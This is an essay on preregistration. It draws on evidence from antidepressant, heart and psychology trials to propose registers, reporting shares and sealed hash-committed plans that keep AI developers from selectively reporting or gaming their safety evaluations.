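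In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, leading journals required registration as a condition of publication, and a 2007 law required it for many American trials. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. Published results still overstated the drugs' effect, but by about 21%, compared with 32% for the older drugs.

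The follow-up lists a registry number for some trials and not for others, which allows a rough check on whether registration helped.

| Negative trials of the newer drugs | Published as negative | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

No registered trial went unpublished. This suggests that registration helped, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, and trials without a registration number may simply be older. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

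Registration did not prevent favourable descriptions. The two registered trials in the middle column appeared only in one paper, which pooled them and departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. The abstract reported a significant benefit, but the trials' separate results, neither significant, began on the fifth page of the results section.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

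In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier trials.

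Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing the main outcome after they see the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, treatment significantly improved an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier share.

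Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Earlier trials also more often measured outcomes such as weight or blood pressure, which may be easier to change than the number of deaths. By a rough count from the paper's list of outcomes, though, the fall remains among trials that measured deaths or illness, where 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

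Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000, because none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were.

### Plans that nobody enforces

A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes. The trials' authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.

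Goldacre and colleagues found breaches in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each trial. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. The team did not judge whether a change was justified or affected a trial's conclusions, so many of the breaches may be harmless. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, which is more time than most readers would spend.

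Legal penalties have not solved the problem either. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in possible fines for late results. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, 36% of completed trials from 2007 had posted results on the official American register, compared with 9–25% in earlier years.

A threat from medical journals seems to have worked better, at least for getting trials registered. In 2004 a committee of medical editors announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. AI developers publish their own model cards, so no editor can refuse them. The nearest equivalent would be for a regulator or a large customer to ignore any safety claim based on an unregistered test.

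### Registered reports

Some journals review a study's question and plan before anyone knows the results, and commit to publishing whatever the researchers find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists are normally right 96% of the time.

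Ordinary preregistration, without a promise to publish, is associated with a smaller difference in the share of positive results. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons. One found 64% positive results in preregistered papers and 79% in others, and the second found 48% and 66%. Both counted some registered reports as preregistered, so the difference for ordinary preregistration may be smaller still. In their own data, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). The early commitment to publish may therefore matter more than the preregistered plan.

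### Protocols for AI tests

Preregistration is still unusual in AI research. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that the field's conferences and journals do not require it, and that NeurIPS, a leading conference, held only small workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for preregistering AI tests. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase. The evaluator may depart from the plan, but must explain every departure in a final report added to the registration at the end of the sixth phase.

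Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards from leading developers contain very little information about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. Their protocol would only partly fix this, because it allows entries that only chosen reviewers can see and leaves others to create a shared repository. A developer could follow it for every published test and still hide the rest. They acknowledge that it doesn't suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work.

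Vaccaro shows how much freedom a researcher has without a plan. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. It combined nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the same study. The results ranged from a reverse effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed a human-like bias and presented them as a check on each other.

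Vaccaro's template asks for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rule for handling refusals and a history of trial runs. Some economists doubt the value of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works. Vaccaro also argues that sharing code is not enough, because the code reproduces the final version but does not reveal the abandoned ones. Researchers who object that any single plan is arbitrary can register a set of versions and a rule for combining them, then report every result.

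*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. Evaluators use these studies to test, for example, whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. The paper gives 33 guidelines based on five principles, and it warns about models that change during a study and comparison-group participants who secretly use AI.

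It also sets a stricter threshold for new findings, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. For 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to about 10%. In a safety study, however, a strict threshold can favour the developer. If a model does help people build a weapon, a small study is more likely to miss the stricter threshold, and the developer can then report that it found no significant effect. The paper's advice to publish the effect size with a confidence interval would reduce this danger.

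According to Carro and colleagues, AISI has said it uses preregistration. It is unclear whether any developer has publicly registered a safety test before running it. Manifund's funding request *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* reports that *Evaluation Cards* found its preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks. The applicant wants money for a tool that would fill this gap, so they benefit if the gap looks large. The figure also concerns public benchmarks, so it reveals little about developers' private tests.

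Developers publish some of their thresholds in advance, such as Anthropic's warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The version Anthropic adopted by August 2026 was arguably better than the earlier one, so a ban on changes would have been a mistake. If each version had a dated entry, readers could have checked the models against both.

### A specimen entry

The table shows what a developer might register for a test of whether its model helps with hacking requests it should refuse. All the details are invented.

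| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Third release candidate, with the system prompt that customers will get |
| Test set | 2,000 attack prompts, which an outside laboratory will draw at random from a private pool after registration |
| Elicitation effort | Four testers spend 40 hours each looking for settings that make an earlier checkpoint give the most harmful help |
| Trial runs so far | Three runs of 200 prompts on earlier checkpoints, with 14, 9 and 11 successful attacks |
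| Number of runs | One run, with one attempt per prompt |
| Exclusions | Only attempts to which the server returned no answer; the developer will publish their number |
| Decision threshold | Release the model only if at most 110 attacks succeed (5.5%) |
| Publication date | June 30, 2027, whatever the result, even if the developer cancels the model |

The threshold is a count to avoid disputes about rounding. Suppose the developer wants to reject models with a true rate of 7% or more. If the attempts are independent, a model at exactly 7% would pass about 0.5% of the time, and one at 5% would pass about 86% of the time. The developer would need more prompts to reject fewer good models.

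The entry would also let readers detect a shortened test. Suppose the model card reports 60 successful attacks in 1,200 attempts, a rate of 5%. Readers who would otherwise think the model had passed could see from the entry that 800 attempts were missing, and that the rate for the full test could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

### The share of tests reported

With a complete register, anyone can calculate how much of its testing a developer reports:

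reporting share = registered tests reported as planned / registered tests due by now

Suppose a developer has registered 50 tests, of which 40 are due. It has reported 30 of those 40 as planned and 4 with a different threshold, and the other 6 are missing. Its reporting share is 30 / 40, or 75%. Dividing by 50 would penalise it for tests that are still running. If 27 of the 34 reported tests found the model safe, the developer can truthfully claim a pass rate of 79%. Among all 40 tests, the rate is between 68% and 83%, depending on the results of the missing six.

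The same calculation works for the antidepressants if the FDA's files serve as the register.

| Trials | In the FDA's files | Published in any form | Published in line with the FDA's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs | 74 | 51 (69%) | 40 (54%) |
| Newer drugs | 30 | 24 (80%) | 22 (73%) |

A record can be strongly biased even when a high share of registered tests is reported. For the older drugs, the 69% combines 97% of positive trials with 39% of negative ones, and under the reporting-odds formula the distortion depends on the ratio of those two rates. A developer could also raise its share by registering many easy tests. If it registered 95 tests that any model would pass and 5 that mattered, it could hide all 5 and still report 95% of its tests. Readers should therefore calculate the share separately for each kind of risk.

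EvalEval, which produced *Evaluation Cards*, already has an online tool that shows which information is missing alongside what has been published, on the principle that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". A register would extend this to private tests, which outsiders otherwise can't know exist.

### Trial runs before registration

Because AI tests are cheap, a developer could run one secretly, see that the model passes, and only then register the test. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about trial runs, but argues that a written history makes lying riskier. Auditors with access to the developer's logs could check that history.

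*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to rule out most secret trial runs. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their full plan on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that came out later, which they could not have tested beforehand. A developer could likewise register a test before it finishes training a model, although the model's earlier checkpoints would give the developer a fair idea of the result.

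A developer that has to run the test again on new prompts after registration loses the benefit of luck. In the earlier example, the 6.7% from the best of ten small tests would return, on average, to the true 10%. But a developer might use trial runs to find a kind of test that its model really does pass, as developers on Chatbot Arena could find the version that voters preferred. New prompts of the same kind would then confirm the good result. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the test.

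### Models that change every week

If a developer updates its model weekly, an entry for one version is soon out of date. The developer could instead register a rule, such as running the same test on every version that reaches customers. One entry would cover 52 versions a year, and readers would notice a missing week. The researchers who registered a plan for future models also set a rule, specifying in advance which companies' models would qualify and which types, such as smaller "mini" versions, they would leave out.

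Repeated tests give an unsafe model more chances to pass. The model with a true rate of 10% had about a 6% chance of scoring below 7% in a test of 200 attempts. If weekly updates did not change that rate, the chance that at least one of 52 versions would pass is about 96%. The rule should therefore specify how the developer will combine results. For example, pooling the last ten weeks would give 2,000 attempts, but it would be slow to reveal a sudden worsening.

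The developer also has to identify each version exactly. Vaccaro points out that a company can change a model's behaviour while keeping it under the same name, and recommends recording the date of access for models used over the internet.

### Tests that must stay secret

Publishing the plan for a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and publishing the questions would let developers train on them. A sealed entry avoids both problems. The developer runs the plan through a hash function, which turns any document into a short code, and publishes only the code. Changing a single word of the plan gives a different code, and finding another document with the same code is practically impossible. When the developer later shows the plan to a regulator or an auditor, the recipient can calculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

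An outsider might guess the wording of a short, predictable plan and check the guess against the code. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before sealing it.

A more serious weakness is that a developer can seal several contradictory plans. It might seal eleven plans with pass marks from 5% to 15%, run the test, and open only a plan under which the model passes. To prevent this, the register would have to number every sealed entry and set a date by which the developer must open it for an auditor. The public could then see how many entries were overdue without seeing their contents. Sealing a plan also shows only that it existed by a certain date, and the developer might already have run the test by then.

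### Surprises

No plan covers everything worth reporting. AISI's hacking incident in July, for example, came to light through its security staff rather than a planned measurement. If evaluators reported only what they had registered, such findings would go unreported. Vaccaro, and Carro and colleagues, both allow unplanned findings if researchers label them as unplanned. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study, disclosing that they had added two outcomes after writing its plan.

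Readers should treat an unplanned finding with more caution than a preregistered one. If testers compare two equally safe models on 100 behaviours, about five will show a significant difference by chance at the 5% level, and a developer could publish only those that favour its new model. An unplanned sign that a model is safer should therefore count for little until a registered test confirms it. An unplanned sign of danger may also be a fluke, but waiting for confirmation could expose people to harm. The developer should publish it immediately and register a follow-up test, so that readers can learn whether the danger is real.
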